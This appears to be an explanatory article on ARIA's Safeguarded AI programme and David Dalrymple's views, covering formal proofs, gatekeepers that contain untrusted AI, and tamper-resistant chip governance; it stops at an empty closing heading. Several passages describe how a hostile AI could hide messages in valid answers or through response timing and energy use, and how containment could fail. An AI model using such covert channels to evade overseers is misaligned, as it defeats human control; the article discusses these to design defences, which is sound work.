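# David "davidad" Dalrymple on Safeguarded AI: the Future of Life Institute interview of January 2025

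## The interview and the programme it described

Safeguarded AI is a research programme of the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public body that funds speculative science and engineering. It started in 2024 with £59 million, and its aim was to find a way to use powerful AI without having to trust it. People would accept the AI's work only if it came with a mathematical guarantee of safety that they could check. David Dalrymple, who writes as "davidad", conceived the programme and was its director when Gus Docker interviewed him for the podcast of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce catastrophic risks from AI and other technologies.

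The Future of Life Institute episode *David Dalrymple on Safeguarded, Transformative AI* (2025) came out on 9 January 2025. It lasts an hour and 40 minutes and has nine chapters.

| Start | Chapter | Approximate length |
|---|---|---|
| 0:00:00 | What is Safeguarded AI? | 16 min |
| 0:16:28 | Implementing Safeguarded AI | 7 min |
| 0:22:58 | Can we trust Safeguarded AIs? | 8 min |
| 0:31:00 | Formalizing more of the world | 7 min |
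| 0:37:34 | The performance cost of verified AI | 10 min |
| 0:47:58 | Changing attitudes towards AI | 5 min |
| 0:52:39 | Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees | 32 min |
| 1:24:15 | Mind uploading | 12 min |
| 1:36:14 | Lessons from David's early life | 4 min |

The first 48 minutes of the interview are about Safeguarded AI. The long chapter on hardware covers a proposal for AI chips that enforce agreed rules on how they are used.

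The Institute published a description and these chapter times with the recording, but no transcript. The main written sources for Dalrymple's position in those months are his *Safeguarded AI* (2024), which is the programme's founding document, and the calls for proposals that ARIA issued between August 2024 and April 2025. He looked back on the period in *Alignment with Awakening*, a 2026 interview with Nathan Labenz on the Cognitive Revolution podcast.

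### Dalrymple before ARIA

Before joining the agency, Dalrymple was a senior software engineer at Twitter and at several startups, co-invented the cryptocurrency Filecoin, and led an international collaboration in neuroscience, according to another podcast interview, The Gradient's *Davidad Dalrymple* (2024). He came to ARIA from a research fellowship in technical AI safety at Oxford.

Dalrymple told Cognitive Revolution that he read Ray Kurzweil's *The Age of Spiritual Machines* in 1999, when he was eight, and for the next ten or fifteen years assumed that very intelligent machines would also be wise. He changed his mind after AlphaGo Zero, a program from the AI company DeepMind that learned the board game Go purely by playing against itself, beat an earlier version trained on huge numbers of human games. He concluded that a machine could become very good at something, including something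 destructive, without learning anything from people. At Oxford he looked for a way to turn wisdom into a quantity that training could optimise, but did not find one and went back to mathematics and containment.

The result was the Open Agency Architecture of 2022, the direct ancestor of Safeguarded AI. *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI* proposed separating jobs that a single neural network often does all at once: learning how the world works and what people want from it, planning, and acting in real time. The plan rested on several hypotheses. One was that people could build a model of the world detailed enough to guide decisions and still understand it in the way scientists understand existing science. Another was that AI could speed up the search for proofs of safety without being able to affect whether the proofs were correct. Dalrymple found all the hypotheses plausible,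 and argued that if one was false, people would find out before deploying the system, so the plan would fail without causing a catastrophe. He expected the work to take 5 to 10 years, finishing between 2027 and 2032. By his account many people thought that absurdly short, and the AI safety entrepreneur Connor Leahy estimated 30 to 60 years.

The episode's eighth chapter is about mind uploading, which means running a person's mind on a computer. Dalrymple wants this for himself, and in 2026 he told Labenz that he would be among the first to do it, after perhaps ten or twenty others, once a superintelligence had developed the necessary nanotechnology. He does not count on uploading to make AI safe. He argued that if machines really had alien values, connecting a brain to one would be more likely to give the person those values than to protect human ones.

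### Proof and testing

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a system has a stated property, rather than testing it on examples. Suppose a lift's doors must never be open while it is moving. A tester might send the lift on a thousand journeys and watch the doors. To prove the property, an engineer writes down the controller's rules and the states the lift can be in, checks that the property holds in the starting state, then shows that no rule leads from a state where it holds to one where it fails. If both steps succeed, the property holds on every journey, including those nobody thought to test. But the proof covers only the rules as written, so if they assume a working door sensor and the sensor sticks, the doors may still open while the lift is moving.

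Software firms already rely on such proofs. Labenz gives the example of a proof that one customer of Amazon's cloud service cannot break out of their own container and affect another's. Dalrymple wanted guarantees about physical systems such as power grids, which are harder to prove because so much about these systems is uncertain. Such a guarantee would therefore state that if condition A holds at time t₀, the probability of outcome B at time t₁ lies within a given range. Proving it requires a world model, which is an explicit mathematical description of how the grid responds to actions, and a safety specification, which states which outcomes are unacceptable and how probable they are allowed to be. An AI would search for the proof, and a small, trusted program would check it. A system that Dalrymple calls a "gatekeeper" would let an AI's output or action through only if it came with a valid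 guarantee.

In mainstream work on AI alignment, developers instead train a model to behave well, for instance by rewarding answers that people or other models judge to be good, and then test it. Dalrymple discusses two kinds of test in the programme thesis. In an evaluation, testers give the model a finite set of prompts, Q, sample its answers and estimate how often they are unsafe. In red-teaming, skilled users try to provoke the worst output they can, and the developers release the model if these users find nothing bad. He objects that although a test that finds a problem is informative, one that finds none shows very little about prompts outside Q. Users also build programs that call a model repeatedly, and the number of ways to arrange those calls grows even faster than the number of possible prompts. Red-teamers are ingenious but few, and cannot try everything.

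In symbols, an evaluation supports a claim about an average:

*mean over q in Q of P(unsafe | q) ≤ p*

The guarantee Dalrymple wanted covers every member of an infinite family I of plausible starting conditions:

*for every C in I, P(unsafe | C) ≤ p*

The average failure rate can be tiny even when one particular prompt produces harm every time. Suppose testers draw 3,000 prompts at random and see no unsafe answer. By a standard statistical rule, they can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about one in a thousand. That result holds only for prompts drawn the same way, so it does not cover an attacker who chooses prompts deliberately.

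People who rely on testing have to trust the model to behave after release as it did before, and trust the testers to recognise an unsafe answer. With a gatekeeper, they have to trust the world model and the specification, the people who audited them, and the program that checks the proof, but not the AI that did the work. Researchers have many explanations for why a trained model might misbehave in new situations, from goals that generalise badly to deliberate deception. Davidad had stressed in 2022 that a proof rules out the misbehaviour whichever explanation is right, provided that the specification describes it.

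That proviso is a weakness of the approach. A guarantee does not cover a harm that the specification omits, and its probability bound is worthless if the world model is wrong in a way that matters. Testing has an advantage here, because testers run the actual model and can come across things nobody had thought to describe. Dalrymple's partial remedy was to keep comparing incoming data with the world model after deployment, so that operators would notice mismatches. Testing also applies to anything a chatbot might do, whereas nobody has a formal specification of a good conversation. The thesis is limited to work in which reliability matters enough to justify the effort of writing a specification.

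### The programme in January 2025

Parliament created ARIA by statute, and the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology sponsors it. Each ARIA programme director assembles a portfolio of outside teams. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio worked with Dalrymple as scientific director. ARIA said the programme's research was meant to open up new options for safety and governance in 3 to 10 years, whereas the research of the UK's AI Safety Institute served policy directly.

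The programme's immediate goal was a demonstration in at least one narrow field, such as balancing an electricity grid or managing clinical trials. There, AI with quantitative guarantees would have to beat existing operations on both performance and robustness, in a setting where full deployment could be worth billions of pounds. Behind this stood a larger hope about international competition. Dalrymple modelled it as a game between two players, each of whom decides whether to use superhuman AI only inside systems with guarantees. A player who holds back earns a fraction α₀ of the value of unrestricted AI for T years, until the dangerous period is over, and the full value afterwards. Dalrymple discounted the future at 5.33% a year. If value accrues evenly, the share that the player keeps is

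*α = α₀(1 − γᵀ) + γᵀ, with γ = 1/1.0533*

Dalrymple put the common perception at 30 years and 3%, which gives a share of about 23%. With those figures, neither player wants restraint, even if the other would agree to it. He hoped that a successful programme would move perceptions to 13 years and 6%, or about 54%, where restraint is rational for each player if the other also chooses it. Nearly all of the gain comes from the shorter wait, because 13 years at the old 3% would give 52%. The argument for the programme therefore depended heavily on speed, and on governments and companies being willing to coordinate once restraint meant giving up less.

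ARIA split the work into three technical areas (TAs), and Dalrymple paired each with a common objection it was supposed to refute. The numbering below is the original, which ARIA changed in 2026.

TA1, the part of the programme that would build the tools, was a response to the objection that nobody can formally specify what safety means in the real world. Mathematicians would define a language for world models, specifications and proofs, and software teams would turn it into a platform that experts in fields such as epidemiology could use without being mathematicians. Social scientists would work out how the people affected by a system could agree on acceptable risks. Everything was to be open-source, because Dalrymple imagined rival countries one day using the same platform to check each other's AI systems.

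TA2, the machine-learning area, was meant to answer the objection that training AI to meet such a specification would cost too much to compete. It was to adapt frontier models to help write the world models, reason with them, verify plans and train controllers. The evidence against the objection would be a controller for a complex system, tested in simulation, that outperformed uncertified rivals and had a verified bound on its risk.

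TA3, which covered applications, addressed the suspicion that nobody would use the results. In its call for application teams, *Safeguarded AI* (2024), ARIA asked for complex problems whose underlying science was already known, and ruled out systems that small changes in starting conditions would make unpredictable. These criteria limited the programme to fields where a world model had a fair chance of being right. ARIA also left out verified software, on the grounds that the AI community already considered it possible and valuable. It said it planned a separate call for that work.

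The funding figures and dates come partly from two calls, both titled *Safeguarded AI*, that ARIA published shortly after the interview. The call of 11 February 2025 was for the software and interfaces, and the call of 2 April 2025 was for machine learning.

| Original area | Planned funding | Main deadlines |
|---|---|---|
| TA1, tools | £14.2m for software and interfaces, besides the theory and social-science grants | Full definition of the language by September 2026; finished software by August or September 2027 |
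| TA2, machine learning | £1m for up to five teams to write plans, then £18m for one organisation | Research throughout 2026 and 2027 |
| TA3, applications | £5.4m for about ten pilot teams, then £8.2m to £8.4m for two to four | Choice of fields by July 2026; products or real pilots by the end of 2027 |

These sums total about £47 million of the £59 million. ARIA's stretch goal was for an operator to be using a Safeguarded AI system in its daily work by 2028.

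In January 2025 most of this was still to come. The theory teams were the furthest along, as their call had closed the previous May. ARIA's programme page, *Safeguarded AI*, lists 22 theory projects, many of them in category theory and probability. Together they were to produce a single, dissertation-length definition of the languages. ARIA had planned to pick its application teams in November 2024. It had not yet opened the competitions for software and machine learning, and the software teams could not finish their part until the theorists had finished theirs.

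The machine-learning grant was the largest single award and had the strictest conditions. In August 2024, ARIA published its *Request for Expressions of Interest* (2024), which sought people to found or host one British non-profit to do the work. A later version put the grant at £18 million. The organisation would have to keep its model weights and even most of its concrete algorithmic ideas secret, and a diverse board would decide on every release with the interests of humanity as its only mission. Dalrymple's reason for the secrecy was that a method for making AI reliably meet any specification would also make it reliably meet a malicious one. ARIA warned applicants that it might fund no one if no team gave it enough confidence, and it later cancelled the area.

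## How the gatekeeper is meant to work

Behind a gatekeeper, a powerful AI designs a much narrower system, such as a small neural network that decides which generators on the power grid to turn up. The powerful AI never controls the grid itself. In July 2026 Dalrymple told Cognitive Revolution that the idea was to treat unsafe AI "kind of like uranium", which engineers keep in a containment vessel while they get useful work from it.

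### From world model to deployment

For a grid, engineers and AI assistants start by writing a world model, which describes the states the grid can be in and how demand, weather and the controller's actions change them. Dalrymple wanted AI to do much of the drafting, such as extracting parameters from spreadsheets and equations from scientific papers. People would then audit the model, because every later proof depends on it. So specialists must be able to read the modelling language, and a computer must be able to reason in it.

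The model also has to represent different kinds of uncertainty. Engineers may know from long records that a power line fails on one day in 10,000. But they may know only that a large customer will draw between 10 and 40 megawatts, with no grounds for calling one figure more likely than another. Economists call this second kind Knightian uncertainty, and a proof accounts for it by holding for every value in the range.

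The safety specification uses the model's terms. It might require the probability of a blackout in any week to stay below one in a million. Dalrymple's own example limits the probability that an AI controller injures someone who would have been unharmed if the controller had done nothing.

The untrusted AI then trains a controller and searches for a certificate that the controller meets the specification. When the checker rejects an attempt, it can return a counterexample for the next round of training. The checker can be much simpler than the AI, because checking a proof is easier than finding one. Similarly, a computer may need years to find the prime factors of a large number, but anyone can confirm the answer by multiplying. A few hundred lines of code can check a formal proof, and people can verify those lines themselves.

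Once the certificate passes, the controller goes into service with a monitor and a backup. If sensor readings contradict the assumptions behind the proof, a simpler controller takes over, which performs less well but has a guarantee for a wider range of conditions. A backup is needed because switching everything off is not always safe, as with a car at speed. Nora Ammann, who later succeeded Dalrymple as programme director, explains in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025) how the backup can also make the proof easier. The advanced controller then needs a guarantee only for the next two steps or so, rather than for all time, and that guarantee has to show that the backup could still bring the system back to safety.

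### The definition and its grades

The fullest account of the idea comes from Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*. Its 17 authors include Yoshua Bengio and the computer scientist Stuart Russell. Under their Definition 3.1, a Guaranteed Safe AI system has a quantitative safety guarantee that comes from one or more world models, one or more safety specifications and a verifier, on these conditions:

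- The specification expresses how much risk society accepts, ideally after collective deliberation.
- The verifier guarantees, in numbers, that the system satisfies the specification relative to the world model. The guarantee may be a proof certificate, a bound on a probability, or an estimate that approaches the right answer as computation increases.
- The world model covers every future effect of the system and its surroundings that matters to the specification, and errs on the side of caution where feasible.

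The definition doesn't restrict how the AI is built, and the AI may remain a black box. However, the specification must be one that a system can satisfy completely. Developers often train AI on a reward that can keep rising, so a strong optimiser can always gain by pushing further. If the specification instead sets a limit on a risk, the system gains nothing more once the risk is below that limit.

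Each part comes in grades, according to how much safety it would give if it worked.

| Part | Weak grades | Middle grades | Strong grades |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model (0–5) | 0: none; 1: a black-box simulator | 3: causal models that experts have fully audited | 4: models proved to agree with the laws of physics; 5: no model, because the specification covers all possible worlds |
| Specification (0–7) | 1: human judges' intuitions; 2: ordinary language that a black-box AI interprets | 3: hand-written rules for limited properties; 5: parts that AI wrote and people audited | 7: everything people might want, in all contexts |
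| Verifier (0–10) | 1–5: various kinds of testing | 6–7: estimates that would cover every case if they ran for ever | 8: estimates with a known error after finite time; 9: a proven bound; 10: a proof that people can read |

A single system can mix grades, with a very strong model of its sensors and a weaker one of the people around it. Dalrymple and colleagues say that strong guarantees need a verifier at grade 8 or above. The programme's thesis also accepted grade 7, provided the method actively searched for the worst case, so ARIA was willing to fund work with weaker guarantees than those the paper called strong.

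### A certificate in miniature

Suppose a controller has to clear an overload on a power line. The overload starts at 2 units. At each step it rises by 1 with probability 0.4 or falls by 1 with probability 0.6. At 0 the task is over, and at 10 the line fails. The AI offers this function as its certificate:

*V(x) = 1.5^(x − 10)*

V is a danger score for an overload of x units. It is always positive, and it equals 1 at failure. A rise multiplies the score by 1.5 and a fall divides it by 1.5, so the checker can confirm that the score never goes up on average:

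*0.4 × V(x + 1) + 0.6 × V(x − 1) = (0.6 + 0.4) × V(x) = V(x)*

The average score at the end therefore cannot exceed the score at the start, V(2), which is about 0.039. Every failed run ends with a score of 1, and no run ends with a negative score, so the chance of failure is at most 3.9%. Mathematicians call such a function a supermartingale, and Dalrymple listed supermartingales among the certificates that the programme's proof language should support. The AI might need an enormous search to find one for a real grid, and the checker would test the same conditions over far more states.

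| What the engineers assume about a rise | True probability of a rise | Certified bound on failure | True chance of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly 0.4 | 0.4 | 3.9% | 2.2% |
| Exactly 0.4 | 0.5 | 3.9% | 20% |
| Between 0.4 and 0.45 | Anywhere in that range | 20% | 2.2% to 7.7% |

If the true probability is 0.5, the line fails five times as often as the certificate allows, because the model was wrong, even though the proof contains no mistake. More cautious engineers might claim only that the probability lies between 0.4 and 0.45. The score must then not rise on average for any probability in that range, so the AI has to replace 1.5 with 11/9, and the bound grows to (9/11)⁸, or about 20%, which is five times the earlier bound.

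A monitor is of limited help here. It would need to observe about 200 steps to distinguish a probability of 0.5 from 0.4 with a 5% false alarm rate and a 90% detection rate. When the true probability is 0.5, a run lasts 16 steps on average, so the monitor would need about 13 runs, and two or three of those would probably have ended in failure by then. Monitoring works best where warning signs build up well before the damage.

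Dalrymple and colleagues also give a rule for adjusting the guarantee to account for uncertainty about the model. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a property proved for n steps holds in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With ε at one in a thousand, the guaranteed minimum is about 90% over 100 steps but only 37% over 1,000. Operators could therefore approve a controller for a short period and require a new proof before extending that period.

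### Modelling enough of the world

Critics doubt that anyone can write good enough models of the systems that matter most. In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), Andrew Dickson gives the example of the rover Perseverance, which landed on Mars in 2021. Its engineers used formal verification to rule out certain bugs in the landing software, but they proved nothing about the descent itself or about what would happen if a transistor failed. Dickson cites an analysis that attributes only about 20% of the risk in Mars missions to software.

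Biology looks harder still. Dickson argues that to predict whether a new virus is dangerous, researchers would have to simulate a human body, with its 36 trillion cells, over several years. In 2022 a leading team simulated 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell. Even with a perfect simulator, researchers would need data about the body's starting state that nobody can collect.

Ammann replies that a model can be true without being precise. For example, a model can support a guarantee by showing that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees, without predicting the exact temperature. For a virus, she proposes checking whether any of its proteins could help it enter a human cell, by modelling how each one interacts with each protein on the cell's surface. If none could, the virus cannot infect anyone. The method would also reject some useful gene therapies, because it gives up precision,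 as the engineers did in the overload example. The biology is still very difficult. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds said that a proposal of this kind would require something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

Steve Omohundro, a co-author of the paper, offered a simpler plan in a comment on Ammann's post. A biosafety board would list the permitted DNA sequences, and a synthesis machine would provably make nothing else. This plan would not need a model of the body. Some readers accused Dickson of attacking a proposal nobody had made, but the paper also describes an AI that would check the risk of any given sequence. The list is more believable than the AI checker, but much less ambitious.

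In 2026 Dalrymple told Cognitive Revolution that people often mistake a world model for a simulator. Nobody can forecast the weather 15 years ahead, but a model might still support a proof that the probability of three hurricanes at once is below 1%. Such a proof could use a limit on the total energy in the system, without simulating every gust. He expects the proofs to be too complicated for anyone to understand, but the scientific assumptions behind them to be simple enough to audit. Many thousands of scientists, or even hundreds of thousands, could work on the audit with help from AI.

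That answer deals with chaos better than with gaps in knowledge. In the discussion under Dickson's post, Omohundro argued that physicists already have a complete theory of everything in ordinary life. Another commenter objected that engineers rarely derive the behaviour of materials from that theory. They use local approximations and measurements, and leave generous margins for what they do not understand. A proof running from particle physics to a power station would have gaps at those points, so in practice people would have to audit an empirical model and keep the margins.

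Dalrymple and colleagues also argue more generally that if AI can carry out complicated plans reliably enough to endanger humanity, the world must be predictable enough to model. But an attacker needs only one plan that works, while a guarantee has to bound the results of every plan. Their stronger argument is that every approach to AI safety assumes something about the world, and a world model at least lets others see and challenge those assumptions.

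### Specifying harm

Writing the specification is hard too. Dickson asks how anyone would define misinformation, given that a genuine photograph can mislead out of context. A commenter in the same discussion gave the example of a program that might send a series of ordinary requests that happen to trigger an unknown bug in a database server on the other side of the world. Proving that this will never happen would require describing every way the rest of the internet can break.

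Defenders of the approach mostly respond by choosing problems where they can avoid the question. For example, engineers can specify that a car must not hit anything without defining what a pedestrian looks like to its camera. Dalrymple's 2026 example is a factory run by a superintelligence. People would only have to prove that its robots make protective masks and nothing else, not that everything it might do is harmless. Ammann concedes that the approach does not suit chatbots, or problems that depend on what particular people decide to do. She recommends it for systems whose science is well understood, such as grids and supply chains.

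This makes the approach more credible but less complete. One commenter on Ammann's post, who had been at the workshop where the paper was drafted, complained that advocates point to closed, well-understood domains to show that the approach is feasible, but to the urgent need for guarantees on general AI to show that it is important. He called it "vaporware" and asked for a demonstration. Ammann argues for its importance indirectly, saying that verified software and infrastructure would leave a rogue AI with fewer things to attack. That is a good reason to do the work, but verifying those systems would not make the AI itself safe.

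### Scaling the proofs

Dickson believed that the proposal guaranteed a failure rate of zero. Martinez Suñe corrected him, explaining that a specification may state an acceptable probability of harm. Hatfield-Dodds objected that nobody can reason mathematically about the billions of numbers inside a large AI model. Ammann largely agrees, which is why the proofs concern the small system that the large model produces. Another reason to model the world instead of the AI is that an environment can be simpler than the system acting in it, as the rules of chess are much simpler than the workings of a program that plays it well.

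Finding proofs has become easier. Ammann noted that success rates on one benchmark of formal mathematics had risen from 26% to 63% in a year. In 2024 Omohundro cited experts who expected AI to prove theorems as well as someone with a doctorate by 2026, a level it has since passed. Dickson had accepted that AI would help with proofs, but he thought it would help much less with models and specifications until it was superintelligent, by which time it would be too late. Ammann expected AI assistants to help sooner, by drafting parts of a model and producing examples that expose its mistakes.

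In the revised programme thesis of May 2026, Ammann accepts that nobody may ever find a neat formula proving that a neural network keeps a power grid stable. She proposes training another network to serve as V, then checking that it meets the conditions. She also says that as AI takes over the search, trust concentrates in the specifications and assumptions that people must audit. The difficulty then lies in those specifications and assumptions, as Dickson said it would.

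### Questions with one best answer

A hostile superintelligence could hide a message in a valid answer. If asked to design a mask, for example, it might choose, from thousands of equally good designs, the one whose pattern contains the message. To prevent this, Dalrymple would have people add perhaps 50 tiebreakers after cost, weight and efficiency, such as the smoothest shape or the most even curvature, until only one design could come first. The AI would have to prove that its answer was both correct and unique.

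If there is only one best design, the AI can only give it or withhold it, which conveys one bit of information. With a million equally good designs, its choice could convey about 20 bits. Ammann suggests that where uniqueness is too hard to prove, people could limit the number of bits instead. A commenter on her post pointed out that the AI might also signal through its response time or energy use, so the container would have to hide those as well. A unique answer could still be harmful. If the specification overlooks a toxic material, the single best mask may be toxic.

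Dalrymple estimates that tasks for which people could write such specifications produce 5 to 12% of GDP. The main cost of verified AI is therefore the value of the work it cannot do. In his programme thesis, the goal was more than 5% of the value of unrestricted AI, with a hope of reaching 20% if the programme succeeded. Share of GDP is a different measure, because AI might add more value in some parts of the economy than in others. If the two measures were the same, the new estimate would meet the goal but fall well short of 20%. In Dalrymple's model of two rivals, a 13-year wait at 5 to 12% would leave each with between 53% and 57% of the value of unrestricted AI.

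The approach also has smaller drawbacks for the tasks that qualify. Cautious models rule out some useful actions, and backup controllers perform less well. But engineers can reuse a model and a specification when a new AI arrives, instead of starting again as testers must. Hatfield-Dodds nevertheless thinks that anyone who used only verified tools in place of general AI would lose to competitors who did not.

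All of this depends on the superintelligence staying in its container. Dalrymple calls that "the easy part", because AI companies already need strong security against spies, and he thinks containers could hold for at least another 20 or 30 years. But a container with a sound design can still fail if someone sets it up wrongly, for example by leaving it connected to the internet.

Dickson also argues that someone who buys a DNA synthesiser with a certificate has to know that the certificate describes that machine, and that the machine has no hidden backdoor or faulty circuit. Someone using a chatbot over the internet has no way to check this. Dickson concludes that guarantees would require continual physical inspection, which AI companies are unlikely to allow. Ammann's answer is to use cryptography to tie each certificate to its system, and to run the system on tamper-resistant chips.

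## Building guarantees into AI chips

Tamper-resistant chips have a larger role in Dalrymple's plan than protecting certificates. A gatekeeper makes the world safer only if everyone with enough computing power to build dangerous AI uses one, and governments cannot see whether their rivals are using one. The longest chapter of the interview is about flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or flexHEG, a proposal for solving this problem.

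Governments could inspect each other's data centres, but the inspectors would learn commercial and military secrets. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025), a report that ARIA commissioned and Dalrymple co-wrote, warns that such inspections could speed up the AI race by spreading technology between rivals. A neutral inspector could protect those secrets by reporting only whether each side was complying, but the major powers don't trust anyone enough to fill that role. The report proposes attaching a device to each AI chip to do the inspector's job.

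### How the device works

A small guarantee processor sits between the AI chip and the rest of the data centre, so all data and instructions pass through it. Its design is public, which lets rival governments check it for hidden functions. It can sign a short statement, for example that training a model took fewer than a certain number of operations, without revealing anything else. It can also block work that breaks a rule.

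A sealed enclosure surrounds both chips. Its walls might contain a fine conducting mesh whose electrical resistance changes if someone drills through it. When the sensors detect a break-in, the device erases its secret keys so nobody can use them to forge statements. It can also destroy the AI chip, for example with a voltage surge from a capacitor.

The processor accepts a new rule only if at least *k* of *n* named parties have digitally signed it. If the parties are five governments and *k* is four, any four can change the rules together, and any two can block a change.

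### What Dalrymple required

Dalrymple (2025), in *flexHEG*, a talk that the AI safety organisation FAR.AI published a month after the interview, listed what such a device must do:

1. The owner can trust it not to leak or alter data, whatever updates arrive later. No authority can use it for covert surveillance.
2. It works without any outgoing connection. Data can come in through a "data diode", a link that physically carries signals in one direction only. A chip could check its own location from satellite signals without reporting it to anyone, and a dangerous AI would gain no new channel to the outside world.
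3. The authorities can trust it to block forbidden computations, even if a foreign government secretly helps the owner. Someone can always cut a chip open, but the chip must then stop working and its data must be unreadable.
4. The owner can trust it to block computations only under published policies, so nobody has a secret off switch.
5. The parties can update policies perhaps every ten minutes, to respond to an emergency. They can also change who must approve updates, so one country could start the system and others join later without new hardware. And they can permanently give up the power to make certain rules.
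6. It works in clusters of any size, at a small running cost.
7. Its cryptography can withstand quantum computers, which may arrive within the hardware's lifetime.

Dalrymple wanted to use these powers for more than limiting training. A country could receive a copy of a rival's model and run it privately and indefinitely, but not retrain it. Governments could also issue 50,000 tradable permits for running advanced AI agents, much as cities issue taxi medallions.

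Two months later, the report he co-wrote concluded that early versions probably could not meet all these requirements. To guarantee that no update would add surveillance, engineers would have to define surveillance in a formal language and write a permanent layer of code that was right the first time. Some rules are also impossible to check on a chip. For example, a search for software flaws looks the same whether the user means to repair them or exploit them. Petrie and colleagues suggest that the best way to protect owners is to use the devices only to verify claims, with no forced updates, though the devices would then no longer stop anyone from breaking the rules.

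### Software without exploitable bugs

The device also needs software that attackers cannot break into. Dalrymple cites HACMS (High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems), a project of the US defence research agency DARPA, as evidence that this is possible. Its teams rebuilt the software of a small quadcopter and of Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a helicopter that can fly without a pilot. The helicopter's new software ran on seL4, a small operating-system core with a mathematical proof that it keeps programs separate. DARPA gave professional hackers access to one part of the helicopter's computer and six weeks to break into the rest, but they failed.

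Dalrymple concluded that a defender who tries hard enough always wins in software. The experiment supports a narrower claim, since the hackers' failure is a test result and the seL4 proof, like any other, depends on its specification and assumptions. Dalrymple acknowledged that attackers could still tamper with the supply chain or use electromagnetic or physical attacks. An AI data centre also needs far more code than a helicopter. He gave the example of adding Nvidia's drivers to seL4 and verifying them, which would take a great deal of work, though AI could do some of it.

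### A cap on training, from agreement to enforcement

Suppose five governments agree that nobody may use more than 10²⁶ operations to train a model. A cluster of 20,000 chips, each performing 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, would reach that limit in about 145 days. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) explains how the chips could enforce the limit.

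Engineers write the cap as a software update, the governments inspect the code, and four of the five sign it. Data-centre operators might not install the update, so each chip stops working unless it gets a new licence every three months, and the licence is valid only with the latest rules. An operator can still delay adopting a new rule for up to three months, far longer than the ten minutes Dalrymple wanted.

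When a training run begins, every chip restarts with an empty memory, and its guarantee processor starts counting operations. Whenever a chip sends data to another, the processor attaches a log of how many operations each chip has contributed so far. The receiving processor merges this log with its own by keeping the higher figure for each chip, *s*:

*c(s) = max(own figure for s, received figure for s)*

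*total = sum of c(s) over all chips ≤ 10²⁶*

The log needs a separate figure for each chip to avoid counting work twice. Suppose chip A performs 2,000 operations and sends the result to chip B, which performs 1,000 more and sends it back. If each chip kept only a running total, A would add B's 3,000, which already includes A's work, to its own 2,000 and get 5,000. With separate figures, A gets the correct total of 3,000. A log for a million chips takes up only about 30 megabytes. When the total reaches the cap, the processors halt the run.

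A developer could try to evade the cap by saving a half-trained model and loading it into a new run as if it were ordinary data. To prevent this, the processors could accept large amounts of outside data only if an auditor had checked where it came from, or if someone had registered a digital fingerprint of it three months earlier. Ten successive runs at the cap would then require more than two years of waiting. However, better algorithms would let developers train more capable models within the same cap, so the governments would have to keep revising it.

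### Designs, costs and timetable

Petrie and Aarne compare four ways to add these functions to AI chips.

| Design | Main advantage | Main weakness | Time needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Built into the chip or its circuit board | Strongest security and best access to data | Needs the manufacturer's help and cannot protect existing chips | 3.7 to 7.9 years to displace unprotected chips in frontier AI |
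| Added to existing servers, for example in place of the network card | Works with chips from several makers | Easier to disconnect | 2 to 4 years if it fits easily |
| New firmware, the low-level code on the chip | Needs no new hardware | A precisely timed voltage glitch may let unauthorised code run | 2 to 4 years for a full system; simple licences could come sooner |
| Software on the server's main processor | Quickest to introduce | Can prove what ran, but cannot stop the owner from running something else | Near term |

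They wanted the system ready for large-scale use by 2027, because companies were planning enormous data centres that might remain in use into the 2030s. The built-in design could not have met that date, because even if manufacturers had started in April 2025, it would not have displaced older chips at the frontier before the end of 2028.

Petrie and Aarne estimate that an outside project could develop a working version for $10 million to $100 million. They guess that data-centre owners would tolerate cost increases of 1–2% normally, 5% if regulations required it, and 20% with strong support from political leaders. Encryption alone could use up the lowest of these allowances, because encrypting an Nvidia H100's fast links to neighbouring chips would take about 3% of its computing power unless the chip had dedicated circuits for the job.

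### Progress by late 2026

Developers have built some of the parts. One flexHEG prototype measures a chip's power use in fine detail, which can help identify the kind of work the chip is doing. Nvidia's "confidential computing" encrypts data and signs records of what software ran, but in 2025 the company did not claim that this feature could resist sophisticated physical tampering. IBM and Private Machines sell small security modules with the highest US government rating for tamper resistance. An enclosure for AI chips is harder to build because it must let out up to 1,200 watts of heat per chip.

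Location checks are closest to wide use. A server sends a chip a message and times the signed reply. Signals cannot travel faster than light, so a reply within 10 milliseconds proves that the chip is less than 1,500 kilometres away. *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* (Dorsey, 2026) reports that developers have demonstrated the method on H100s.

The US Congress is considering a Chip Security Act that would require exporters to help detect smuggling. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the version that a House committee passed in March 2026. That version would give the Commerce Department a year to require a security mechanism on exported AI chips, but periodic inspections would meet that requirement. Rehman, who has no legal training, objects that owners could move smuggled chips before an inspection unless it was random or at short notice.

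The chip industry's trade association called the tracking requirements "potentially infeasible". But Nvidia privately told Bill Foster, a congressman who co-sponsors the bill, that it could meet them, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). PolicyRisk's *Chip Security Act* summarises a version of the bill that is closer to flexHEG. That version would have the Commerce Department study tamper prevention and workload verification within a year, and possibly require them within two years after that.

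On 3 December 2026 Tim Scott, chair of the Senate Banking Committee, agreed to attach this bill and two others to the annual defence bill. This was the last approval congressional leaders needed, Faisal (2026) reported in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, but Congress had yet to pass the final text. One of the other two bills would ban sales of Nvidia's Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months.

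These bills do little to bring about the agreement Dalrymple wanted. One country would impose the checks on others without offering any guarantee about its own AI. If China cannot buy the chips, it has more reason to build data centres with chips that carry no American device. Chow (2026), in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, reported China's hostile reaction in July.

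### Objections

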